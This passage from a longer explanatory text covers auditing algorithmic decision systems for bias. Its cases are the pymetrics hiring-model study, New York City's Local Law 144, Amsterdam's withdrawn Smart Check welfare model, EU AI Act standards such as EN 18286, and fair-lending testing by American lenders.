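The researchers counted a position as showing adverse impact if it failed the four-fifths rule and the difference between the groups was statistically significant. With all positions pooled, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is consistent with the company's conclusion.

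The results differed when each position was audited separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data, 82 (10.62%) showed adverse impact against Black applicants. These positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.87% of all the applications Black applicants made. The share of applications is higher than the share of positions because the 82 positions attracted more Black applicants than average, and a larger number of applicants also makes a gap easier to detect.

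Most of those 39,986 applications would have had the same result without the gap. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants to each of these positions at the rate of the most-recommended group, another 11,513 applications would have led to a recommendation. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, reports that 26% of Black applicants applied to such positions. In the paper, 26% is the share of their applications, and the share of applicants is 30.70%.

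For Asian applicants, 5.32% of positions showed adverse impact, and those positions received 14.74% of Asian applicants' applications. The share of positions showing adverse impact was below 1% for both Hispanic and white applicants. Seventeen positions showed adverse impact against women and one against men.

Pooling positions within the same occupation still hid failures in individual positions. Across 48 computing and mathematical positions, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the limit, but eight of them failed when the researchers tested each position separately.

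The study also covers the combined groups that the 2021 audit left out. About 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. This figure can't be compared directly with the 25.87%, because the researchers measured Black women against the most successful group in a larger set, which tends to lower the ratio.

The findings are consistent with the cooperative audit, because a model can pass a test on past players and still fail on the people who apply for one job, a risk Wilson and colleagues had described. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed its models, so they cannot confirm that this explains the findings.

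The findings do not prove that any employer broke the law, because a business need can justify adverse impact. The researchers had no independent evidence of whether the games identify good employees, and did not know whom the employers hired. They also applied American guidelines to applicants from many countries. Only 16% of applicants named the United States as their country, and more than half did not name a country.

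The records on race are also incomplete, since only about 40% of applicants stated theirs. The researchers think they probably undercounted the harm, because they had to leave out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who reported their race. The number of affected people is plausibly an undercount, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who reported their race differ from those who did not.

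Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The radio programme Marketplace could not reach pymetrics before it published *AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds* (2026). Pymetrics had shared its data voluntarily, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their results may discourage others from doing so. They suggest that lawmakers consider requiring hiring software companies to give researchers access, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms.

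### False alarms and missed gaps

Testing each position separately leaves fewer applicants in each test, and the four-fifths rule is unreliable when few people apply. Suppose 15 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 8 from one group and 6 from the other pass. The ratio of their pass rates is 0.75, which fails the rule. If one more person from the second group had passed, the ratio would have been 0.88, which passes. Even if everyone had the same 50% chance of passing, one group's rate would fall below four-fifths of the other's about 53% of the time.

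Auditors therefore also ask whether chance could easily explain the difference. Bommasani and colleagues use a standard test:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the pass rates of the two groups, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the pass rate of both groups combined. If the true rates are equal and the samples are large, z falls outside −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time. In the job with 15 applicants from each group, z is 0.7, so the gap could easily be due to chance. In the earlier example, z is 3.3 for job 1 and 2.7 for job 2, where s₁ is group B's rate because it is higher. Pooling the two jobs gives a z of only 1.7, so it would have hidden the problem in this test too.

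An auditor who tests hundreds of positions will still get false alarms. With a 5% error rate, 772 tests would produce about 39 significant results even if there were no real gaps. The researchers reduced this risk with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which uses each test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the true rates were equal.

Suppose five positions have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. The correction compares them, in order, with limits of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The auditor finds the last p-value within its limit, here 0.028, and flags that position and those before it. Without the correction, the auditor would also flag the position with 0.045. The correction is designed to keep the average share of false alarms among the flagged positions to at most 5%.

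Before the correction, 136 of the 772 positions (17.6%) showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and afterwards 82 did. The lower figure better describes pymetrics as a whole, but Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected result may matter just as much to a regulator investigating one employer over one position.

These safeguards also make real gaps easier to miss. If 120 of 200 white applicants and 8 of 20 Black applicants pass, the ratio of their pass rates is 0.67, but z is only 1.7, so the auditor would not flag the position. The auditor should report this result as inconclusive, not as evidence that the position is fair. If the model stays the same, the auditor should add the next year's applicants to the test.

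### People rejected everywhere

Comparing groups can miss another harm, in which the same person fails repeatedly. pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for up to 330 days, so someone who applies to two employers may get two decisions based on one performance. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models in use at more than one company. Someone who applies to two companies that use the same model gets the same score from both.

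Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). If every position rejected applications at the average rate of 41.8% and the decisions were unrelated, only about 3% of people would be rejected from all four (0.418⁴). This comparison is rough because some positions are more selective than others. The researchers instead used each position's actual rejection rate, and still found more people rejected everywhere than unrelated decisions would produce.

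The most widely reported figure is that 4% of people who applied to ten positions failed at all of them. Only 522 people in the data applied to exactly ten, so the 4% is about 21 people. About 84% of applicants applied only once, so they could not have failed repeatedly.

To find out whether applying more widely would have helped, the researchers asked pymetrics to run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants. Each of the 939 people with results passed at least 52 models. Since nobody applies for every job, the researchers also drew positions from a more realistic range for each person. It then took 25 applications to bring the chance of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been unrelated.

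Repeated rejection may be fair, because someone unsuited to a set of jobs might also be rejected by unrelated assessors. The study has no measure of suitability. For comparison, the researchers analysed the field experiment mentioned earlier, with about 83,000 invented applications, and found that its rejections were consistent with unrelated decisions. But the résumés in that experiment were designed to appeal equally to employers. Real applicants vary more, so more of them would probably be rejected repeatedly, whoever assessed them. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the effect comes from the shared software.

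Reusing scores still gives applicants fewer independent chances than they probably expect. Auditors could not detect this by examining one employer, because they would need records of the same people at several companies. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that government agencies use their investigative powers to get such records from software suppliers.

### New York City's Local Law 144

In 2021, New York City passed the first law aimed directly at hiring algorithms. The law, Local Law 144, has required independent bias audits of the automated tools employers use in hiring decisions since 5 July 2023 (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*). The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses such a tool. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result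 and go on using the tool.

The rules leave many decisions to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can leave out some historical data, such as a particular period, if the published results disclose this. Two auditors could therefore examine the same tool and report different ratios without either breaking the rules. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for an auditing company, report that the reliability of the data and the choice of groups were among the problems they had when building software for these audits.

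The city's guidance may also encourage pooling. It describes a software supplier that gives an auditor historical data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues say the sample calculation appears to merge all of it. An auditor who merged the data for the two jobs in the example above would publish a ratio of 0.83, and applicants would not learn that both jobs fail the four-fifths rule. The researchers recommend that auditors calculate a ratio for each position. For a small employer, many of those ratios would be inconclusive, so the published summary should also state how many applicants each ratio is based on.

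Employers have considerable freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. Wright and others call the result "null compliance" in a 2024 study cited by Bommasani and colleagues. If an employer has not published an audit, applicants cannot tell from its website whether it is breaking the law or has concluded that its software falls outside the law's definition.

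## Testing in live use, monitoring and withdrawal: Amsterdam's welfare model

Audits of past outcomes detect unfairness only after it has affected people. An organisation can detect some of it earlier by testing a model on real cases before relying on it. Amsterdam did this with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, and dropped it in November 2023.

The case is unusually well documented because the city let journalists examine it. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Privacy law barred the city from handing over applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to city staff, who ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains. The published methodology, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying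 to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, acknowledges that the journalists had to trust the city's figures and that the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

### What Smart Check was for

In Amsterdam, a caseworker screens each welfare application and can send suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced, and the investigation may delay her payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025, republished from MIT Technology Review).

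In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over the first screening. It wanted to carry out fewer investigations, find real problems in a larger share of them, and screen with less bias than caseworkers did. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

Officials had reason to be careful. The Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm's risk profiles, and it resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

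For Smart Check, the city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that people can interpret. It had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went forward for investigation.

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, but more than half of the training records had the label "investigation worthy", because the data covered only people already selected for investigation. The city also admitted that its labels depended on subjective judgment.

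### The first test and the repair

The team first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

To judge fairness, the city used the "false positive share", the number of people the model wrongly flags divided by everyone in the group. It chose this measure because a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and it wanted each group to carry an equal share of that burden. The original model gave these results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

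| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure (second row), non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to face a needless investigation. But flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often than flags on non-Dutch applicants (last row). The figures also imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data warranted investigation, far above the 7% that caseworkers normally flagged.

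The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

The team then reweighted the training data by nationality, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. It did not try to correct any other gap. Lighthouse Reports later found that the reweighting had widened the gap between parents caring full-time for children and other applicants. These parents had already been wrongly flagged more often, but the city's bias analysis had not covered parenthood. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

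Amsterdam had some warning that such a fix might not work. CBS's *Research into fair and explainable algorithms* describes a study that Goedhart completed at the municipality in October 2020. She concluded that formulas meant to make an algorithm fairer do not always work, and that the quality of the original dataset matters most.

### The reviewers and the Participation Council

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city also assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights. Before the pilot, it told the public in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

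The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, represents the people the model would score. It heard the team's plans in late 2021 and advised the city to stop in March 2022. It argued that processing everyone's data in this way was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that using age as a risk factor was discriminatory. The team removed age and some other inputs but continued the project.

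Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that balancing the data by nationality would not protect narrower groups, such as women with a migration background. The elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, shortly before the pilot.

### The live pilot

The pilot began in April 2023 according to the city, or in June according to the journalists, and ran until August. Nearly 1,600 applications went through the model, this time with real consequences. Under the procedure in the register, an enforcement employee first checked whether a flagged application needed investigation. A second employee investigated it, and a third made the final decision on the benefit.

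The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better than they were at finding applications that deserved to be flagged.

The city's summary on Openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. It reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Both accounts of false positives could be true if the city counted them as a share of the people flagged. For example, if caseworkers flag 200 people, 110 of them wrongly, and a model flags 300, 159 of them wrongly, the share of flags that are wrong falls from 55% to 53%, but 49 more people are investigated needlessly.

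The word "inconclusive" is also defensible. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 11% of the women and 9% of the men (invented rates), women would be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged. But the gap would be two percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.9 points, so chance could explain it. If both rates were higher and women were still 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, the evidence of bias would be stronger.

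The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain because the sources disagree about how the pilot worked. Pulitzer Center's article says a person reviewed the same applications as the model, but the methodology says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. If the methodology is right, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier results, on different applicants.

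Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to refine it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, decided to stop instead, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Did the safeguards work?

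Supporters of the process can point out that the city tested for bias before the model affected anyone, limited the pilot, and withdrew the model within months of getting bad results. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested its own welfare model for bias against vulnerable groups. Amsterdam's failure cost about half a million euros and led to some needless investigations, but this was minor compared with the childcare benefits scandal. The argument is strong on the amount of harm avoided but weaker on how the city decided to stop, because the team that ran the safeguards wanted to continue and a politician overruled it.

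De Zwart thinks the city used every recommended tool on "fundamentally a bad idea". On this view, the reviewers examined how to build the model well, while only the Participation Council asked whether to build it, and the city did not accept its answer. The city could have spent the money on more staff to talk to applicants. De Zwart also suggests an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. The pilot partly supports De Zwart's criticism, because a model that increased the number of investigations was even less proportionate than the one the council had objected to. But the council's argument that fraud is rare also applies to screening by caseworkers, and the city was not going to stop checking applications.

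Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objects that ending the project was "a decision to go back to the analog process", which the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on it. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the old process discriminated and says the council had always said so. Her position is consistent, because evidence of the caseworkers' bias is a reason to reform their work but does not make the model fairer.

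The city could have dropped the model and also run the same tests on its caseworkers, and it has since moved partly in that direction. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 draft letter to the city council, the alderman accepts that the city cannot prevent bias, because everyone has some. He announces a pilot that will add random checks to those prompted by a suspicion, to see whether bias plays a part.

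Some critics would go further and select only at random. A researcher interviewed by Werkend NL (2022) notes that Amsterdam's police sometimes pick every tenth person for a search to avoid ethnic profiling. Random selection treats groups alike, but if 5% of applications contain serious problems, an average of 95 in every 100 random investigations will find none. Random selection is therefore easier to justify for a quick check of documents than for a home visit.

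### From a silent trial to a limited pilot

Before a model affects anyone, an organisation can run it silently, so that it scores real cases while staff decide as usual without seeing the scores. Specialists then check samples of both flagged and unflagged cases, because any errors the model missed are in the unflagged ones. If the team changes the model after seeing the results, the new version needs another silent trial on new cases. Amsterdam went from the reweighting to a pilot with real consequences. A second trial might have revealed the reversed bias before the pilot.

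A silent trial cannot show how people will act on the scores. Hilde Weerts, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that one can only really establish discrimination once it has occurred. This is a reason to start live use on a small scale.

In a live pilot, the organisation should assign cases at random to the model or to the existing process, so that it can compare the two over the same weeks and on similar people. The investigators should not know which process flagged a case. If they know the model gave it a high score, they may look harder and find more, and the model will seem more accurate than it is.

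The organisation should also work out beforehand how many cases it needs. If the model wrongly flags about 10% of both women and men, showing that the true gap between the two rates is below two percentage points would take about 1,730 people of each sex, and either group alone would be larger than Amsterdam's whole pilot.

### Stopping rules

Amsterdam did have a condition for continuing. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the alderman stopped because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. No pilot of any size could meet that condition, so the decision was bound to depend on how much doubt the alderman would accept once he had seen the results. A usable rule states the amount in advance. For Smart Check, the city might have written:

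*The pilot stops at once if the model flags more than 10% of applications in any month. It ends after 3,500 applications. The city will adopt the model only if the results show, with 95% confidence, that wrong flags differ by less than two percentage points between women and men and between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and that the model finds more serious errors per 100 investigations than caseworkers do.*

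An inconclusive result counts against the model, as in the draft European standard, so the city would go back to the old process. The two-point limit would also be hard to meet with 3,500 applications if there were any true gap, or if one nationality group were much smaller than the other. To have a realistic chance of adopting a fair model, a city would need a longer pilot or a wider limit.

Checking the results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If there is no true gap, testing the accumulating data ten times at equal intervals raises that chance from the usual 5% to about 19%. This may be acceptable for a rule that pauses a pilot, since a false alarm only delays the pilot. Repeated testing is more dangerous when a team is looking for permission to continue, because the team can stop testing at the first favourable result.

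### Monitoring and changed populations

After a model passes its pilot, the organisation should keep repeating the group comparisons, including for groups that nobody set out to protect, such as parents in Amsterdam. Results for small or combined groups may take a year or more to become informative.

The model can also fail because the people it scores differ from those in its training data, and in Smart Check's case they differed from the start. Suppose that half of the people in the training data needed investigation, but only 7% of real applicants do. A score of 0.56, the city's threshold, means odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27 to 1. The odds in the training data were 1 to 1 before taking the inputs into account, so the inputs multiplied them by 1.27. Among real applicants the starting odds are 0.07 / 0.93, or 0.075, and multiplying by 1.27 gives 0.096. An application at the threshold would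 therefore have had about a 9% chance of needing investigation. To flag only applications with a real chance of at least 56%, the city would have had to set the threshold at about 0.94.

This calculation assumes that the inputs relate to errors in the same way in both sets of people, which is doubtful because caseworkers chose one of the sets. It still supports Lighthouse Reports' view that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have fixed this. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Chance may account for part of it, and applicants in 2023 may have differed from those in 2021.

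The share of cases that the model flags gives the quickest warning of a changed population, because it is available the same day. The averages of the inputs are available almost as soon. If 30% of applicants in the training data had claimed benefits before and 45% of this month's have, someone should find out why before trusting the scores. Accuracy takes longer to measure because it depends on finished investigations.

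### How investigations distort the next model's data

An organisation that investigates only the people its model flags learns nothing about the rest. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants, A and B, each include 100 people whose applications contain a serious error. Investigators check 200 people from A and 50 from B, choosing no better than chance within each group, and find 20 errors in A and 5 in B.

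If developers treat everyone who wasn't investigated as having made no error, the error rate appears to be 2% in group A and 0.5% in group B. A new model trained on these records will rate A as four times as risky, although the true rates are equal. If the model then directs all 250 investigations to A, investigators will find about 25 errors there and none in B. These results will seem to confirm the model, and retraining on them will make the mistake worse.

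Amsterdam's training data left out people who were never investigated, which creates a different distortion. Suppose caseworkers investigate members of group A on slight suspicion but members of group B only on strong suspicion. They might find errors in 10% of the investigations in A and 50% of those in B, and a model trained on these records would treat B as the riskier group. Such a model can therefore be biased against either group, depending on how caseworkers chose whom to investigate.

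Random checks fix both problems. The city could also check a random 5% of the people the model did not flag. In B that means 50 of the 1,000, with about 5 errors among them. Each checked person represents 20 people, so the estimate is 100 errors, which is correct. In A, the 25 errors among the flagged people plus about 75 estimated among the other 750 also come to 100. With so few checks, the estimates would vary considerably from year to year, so the city would need to combine several years or check more people. When developers train the next model, they should give each randomly checked record a weight of 20, because it represents 20 people.

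### Appeals and complaints

People who challenge a decision supply evidence that the organisation did not select. Appeals helped to expose discrimination in the checks that the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, made on students' grants. In June 2023, journalists reported that more than 95% of the students appealing had a migration background, according to Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education*. That figure was a good reason to examine the whole process, but it did not prove bias on its own, since some groups may be more willing to appeal or have better access to a lawyer. A later analysis of the agency's data supported a finding of indirect discrimination.

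Appeals can also miss the most important harm, an unwarranted investigation. An applicant whom Smart Check wrongly flagged might be investigated and then receive her benefit. She would have no refusal to appeal against, even though the city's fairness measure counted cases like hers. A city therefore needs a way for people to object to the investigation itself.

It also has to record complaints in a form that someone can analyse. From 2021 to 2023, Amsterdam's welfare services received 301 complaints about how staff treated people but did not sort them further, according to Gemeente Amsterdam. Only four complaints since 2020 had the word "discrimination" in their subject description. This does not show that discrimination was rare, because applicants seldom know how the city treated anyone else.

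For each successful appeal, staff should correct the applicant's record and use the decision log to trace the error and find other applicants it affected. They should then replace the old label with the corrected outcome before retraining the model. However, a right of appeal is not enough to win people over. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports on a study in which the prospect of a right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it.

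### Withdrawing a model

Amsterdam could stop quickly because its caseworkers still knew how to screen applications. An organisation that dismisses its staff once a model goes live may be unable to switch the model off, even when its own stopping rule requires it. Organisations should keep enough trained people to take over, and test occasionally that they can.

Switching off the model does not undo its earlier effects, so the organisation should use the decision log to find everyone the model flagged, close investigations that rest only on its score, and review any refusals or penalties that followed. It should tell these people what happened, because they may have lost money or spent weeks without an income. It should keep the model and its records until the time for complaints has passed. It should also mark the cases the model selected, so that a later team does not train a new model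 on them without knowing how they were chosen.

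## Why the four requirements are being written into one standard

Amsterdam saw Smart Check's results before it decided how much doubt about bias it would accept. People who want a single standard for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics hope to force such decisions earlier and to make one organisation keep the evidence behind those decisions.

Europe is getting one law and several linked standards. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the first standard, on quality management, as part of a set that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. The committee drafting the standards has a "Technical Coherence Forum" where its members discuss issues that affect more than one of them.

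### The case for joining them

The four requirements depend on one another. Contrary to a common argument for this dependence, people can find bias in a system they cannot inspect. ProPublica found unequal error rates in COMPAS without seeing the formula. But people who cannot see inside a system will struggle to find the cause of a gap, and therefore to repair it.

For example, *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports that many American lenders withhold data on race from the staff who build their models, so that nobody can use race in a model. Some of these staff could not see the results of the bias tests either. One engineer said they learned only that they had to change a model, and did not know how. The lender had found the bias and employed people who could have fixed it, but did not give them the information they needed.

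Repair also requires someone who is responsible for the result. If no named person has to act on a failed test, the lender can file the report and change nothing.

The demands also conflict, and somebody has to settle the conflicts. Suppose a lender's privacy staff insist that applicants give randomised answers about their sex. The fairness test would then need about four times as many applicants, which a small lender might not have. Under separate standards, the privacy staff could meet their own standard while preventing the fairness team from meeting its. If both had to agree on one plan, they might let a trusted party hold the true answers and add a small random error to the totals.

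The last argument for a single standard is that the same evidence can meet several of the requirements. An auditor can use a decision log to compare groups, an applicant can use it to get reasons, and a manager can use it to trace a mistake. An employer that buys hiring software wants evidence for all these purposes from its supplier, and a supplier with fifty customers would rather prepare one file for all of them than answer a separate questionnaire from each.

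EU lawmakers have accepted a similar argument for products that fall under both the AI Act and another product law. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the European Commission must now request unified standards, so that makers of such products can follow one set instead of two. The European Union expects this to reduce duplicate testing and paperwork and lower costs, especially for small companies. These benefits go to businesses, and they help applicants only if companies spend some of the savings on better tests, which nothing obliges them to do.

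### The case against

A single certificate can hide how an organisation chose between conflicting requirements. Suppose one lender gives every applicant a detailed explanation and accepts that an attacker might learn something about its training data. Another gives three short reasons and protects the data better. Both could be certified for transparency and privacy, and a buyer or regulator who saw only the certificates would not know that the lenders had made opposite decisions. A joint standard should therefore require a written record of each conflict, the options the organisation rejected, and the person who made the decision.

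Combining the requirements may also make reviews shallower. Someone who can check a differential privacy guarantee may know little about disparate impact, and a reviewer with a week to cover all four requirements will probably rely on documents for at least some of them.

"Ethics" is the hardest to defend as a separate heading, because once privacy, fairness and accountability have their own requirements, it is unclear what else an auditor would test under it. Two auditors could disagree about whether a system is ethical and have no agreed way to settle the question. But they can test some of what people mean by the word, such as whether the organisation used data only as people had agreed, consulted those affected before the design was final, and considered not building the system at all.

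An auditor could have confirmed that Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, but not that the city was right to overrule it. Even so, requiring the city to answer the council's objections in writing, and to name the official responsible, would have been more useful than a general instruction to act ethically. The ethics requirement is probably most useful as a reminder to write down specific duties that fairness, accountability and transparency leave out.

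### Where the AI Act puts each demand

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act address many of the same concerns as FATE, though the Act does not use that term. They set requirements that providers of high-risk systems, such as credit scoring and hiring tools, have to meet.

| Article | What the provider must do | Demand it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test against measures and thresholds set in advance | Ethics and fairness |
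| 10, data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine it for bias | Fairness |
| 11, documentation | Describe the system before it goes on the market, and keep the description up to date | Accountability and transparency |
| 12, record-keeping | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | Accountability |
| 13, information for deployers | Supply instructions that let deployers interpret the output and know its limits | Transparency |
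| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, overrule and stop it | Accountability and ethics |
| 15, accuracy and security | Reach a suitable level of accuracy, resist errors and attacks, and limit feedback loops in systems that keep learning | Reliability, which supports the rest |

The articles deal with ethics mainly as "fundamental rights", and none does so by name. This is an improvement, because courts have spent decades deciding what those rights require.

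The seven articles match the transparency requirement less closely. Article 13 requires information to be given to the company that uses the system, not to the person it assesses, who has to rely on the GDPR and Article 86, both described earlier. The seven articles also do not settle who inside a company answers for a failure. Article 17 addresses this by requiring a quality management system that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff.

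The Digital Omnibus delayed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit, employment and welfare. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the duties begin on 2 August 2028. The European Union says the Act had become a heavier burden than expected partly because standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up.

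According to Orrick, providers of systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 have to comply only if they substantially modify the system after that date, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A lender could therefore launch a credit model in November 2027 and stay outside the new requirements as long as it did not substantially modify the model. This creates an unfortunate incentive to avoid updates, which a model needs when its applicants change. The strength of that incentive will depend on whether regulators count retraining as a substantial modification.

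### What EN 18286 covers and what its citation does

EN 18286 describes a quality management system, the policies, procedures and responsibilities a company uses to control how it designs, tests, documents and monitors its AI systems. CEN and CENELEC published it in July 2026. On 14 October it became the first AI Act standard that the Commission cited in the EU's Official Journal, Napolitano reports.

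A standard gains its legal effect through citation, when the European Commission publishes a reference to it. In a reply to the EU's Ombudsman, the Commission explains that it usually requests a standard, a standards body drafts it, and the Commission checks the result against the law before citing it. A company that follows the cited standard then benefits from a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities treat it as complying with the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Companies can comply in another way, but they have to show that they meet the requirements themselves.

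The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers, and EN 18286 covers Article 17. Suppose a lender follows it perfectly. It has a written procedure for bias tests, a named approver and a system for complaints. Its model approves 80% of creditworthy men and 66% of creditworthy women. The lender may presume that its management system meets Article 17, but not that its data meets Article 10 or that its model is accurate enough for Article 15. For bias, it has to wait until the Commission cites a standard such as prEN 18283, or argue from the text of the law.

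EN 18286 may make it harder for the lender to say that nobody knew about the 14-point gap between men and women or was responsible for dealing with it. The standard does not directly change the gap, although CEN-CENELEC writes that it "changes everything".

### Certifying a process or testing a result

The older international documents have the same limit. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for managing AI across an organisation. A certifier examines the organisation's procedures and issues a certificate if they are satisfactory.

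The EU's AI Office said in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the AI Act, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. A comparison by the British standards body BSI (2026) shows some of the gaps. Article 17 of the Act requires a company to verify and validate each AI system, while ISO/IEC 42001 has requirements for the general process and a set of controls from which the company selects. The standard also contains nothing on reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities.

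IEEE 7003, from the engineering association IEEE, deals specifically with bias. It guides developers through identifying the people a system affects, checking whether the data represents them, and recording the risks in a "bias profile", a term the European draft also uses. But it does not set a maximum permissible gap.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework is voluntary guidance, and NIST does not certify anyone against it. It has four parts: govern, map, measure and manage. It encourages organisations to measure bias and lets them decide how much risk to tolerate.

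ISO/IEC 42001 certifies a process, IEEE 7003 describes one, and the NIST framework advises on one. None of them tests whether a model's results fall within a fixed limit. The draft prEN 18283 comes closest because it requires providers to run tests, but it lets them choose the tolerance. An employer that receives a certificate from a supplier should therefore ask for the test results too.

One reason for this reluctance is that EN 18286 applies to all sectors, and its committee cannot sensibly choose one acceptable gap for all of them. A three-point gap in approval rates for small loans and a three-point gap in missed cancers are not equally serious. Limits on outcomes would have to come from rules for particular fields, and American lending has the longest experience with such rules.

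### How American lenders test for discrimination

US lenders have had a legal duty not to discriminate for about fifty years, and many have used scoring formulas for most of that time. Black and colleagues call lenders' fair lending programmes probably the longest-running example of algorithmic fairness in practice. They interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators, after approaching more than 100, and recorded about 38 hours of interviews.

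Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a designated team that monitored compliance with fair lending law. Almost all believed they had to test their models for discrimination, and they had procedures for doing so. By contrast, few practitioners in the Calgary interviews used explicit fairness measures, although the two samples are too small and too different to compare precisely.

The procedures have a common outline. Staff first rate a model's risk, which is higher the more directly its output affects a customer. They then review the inputs, often sorting them into red, yellow and green lists. Red inputs are banned, yellow ones need further study, and green ones have a clear connection to credit. For models that approve or price loans, staff usually also do a full comparison of outcomes between groups.

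Beyond this outline, practice varies greatly. Some lenders compare approval rates. One interviewee's institution compared how often Black and white borrowers had defaulted in the past, and considered a model low-risk if its predictions did not widen the gap. Using this test means accepting the historical gap as a fair starting point, so it would miss a model that exactly repeated the effects of past discrimination.

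Searches for a less discriminatory alternative vary just as widely. Most interviewees described removing one input at a time and retraining, which is the method given earlier for finding proxies. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1% to 2% of the best. Several people who used or knew both methods said removing single inputs no longer works for complex models. This is plausible, because such a model can reconstruct a missing input from combinations of the others.

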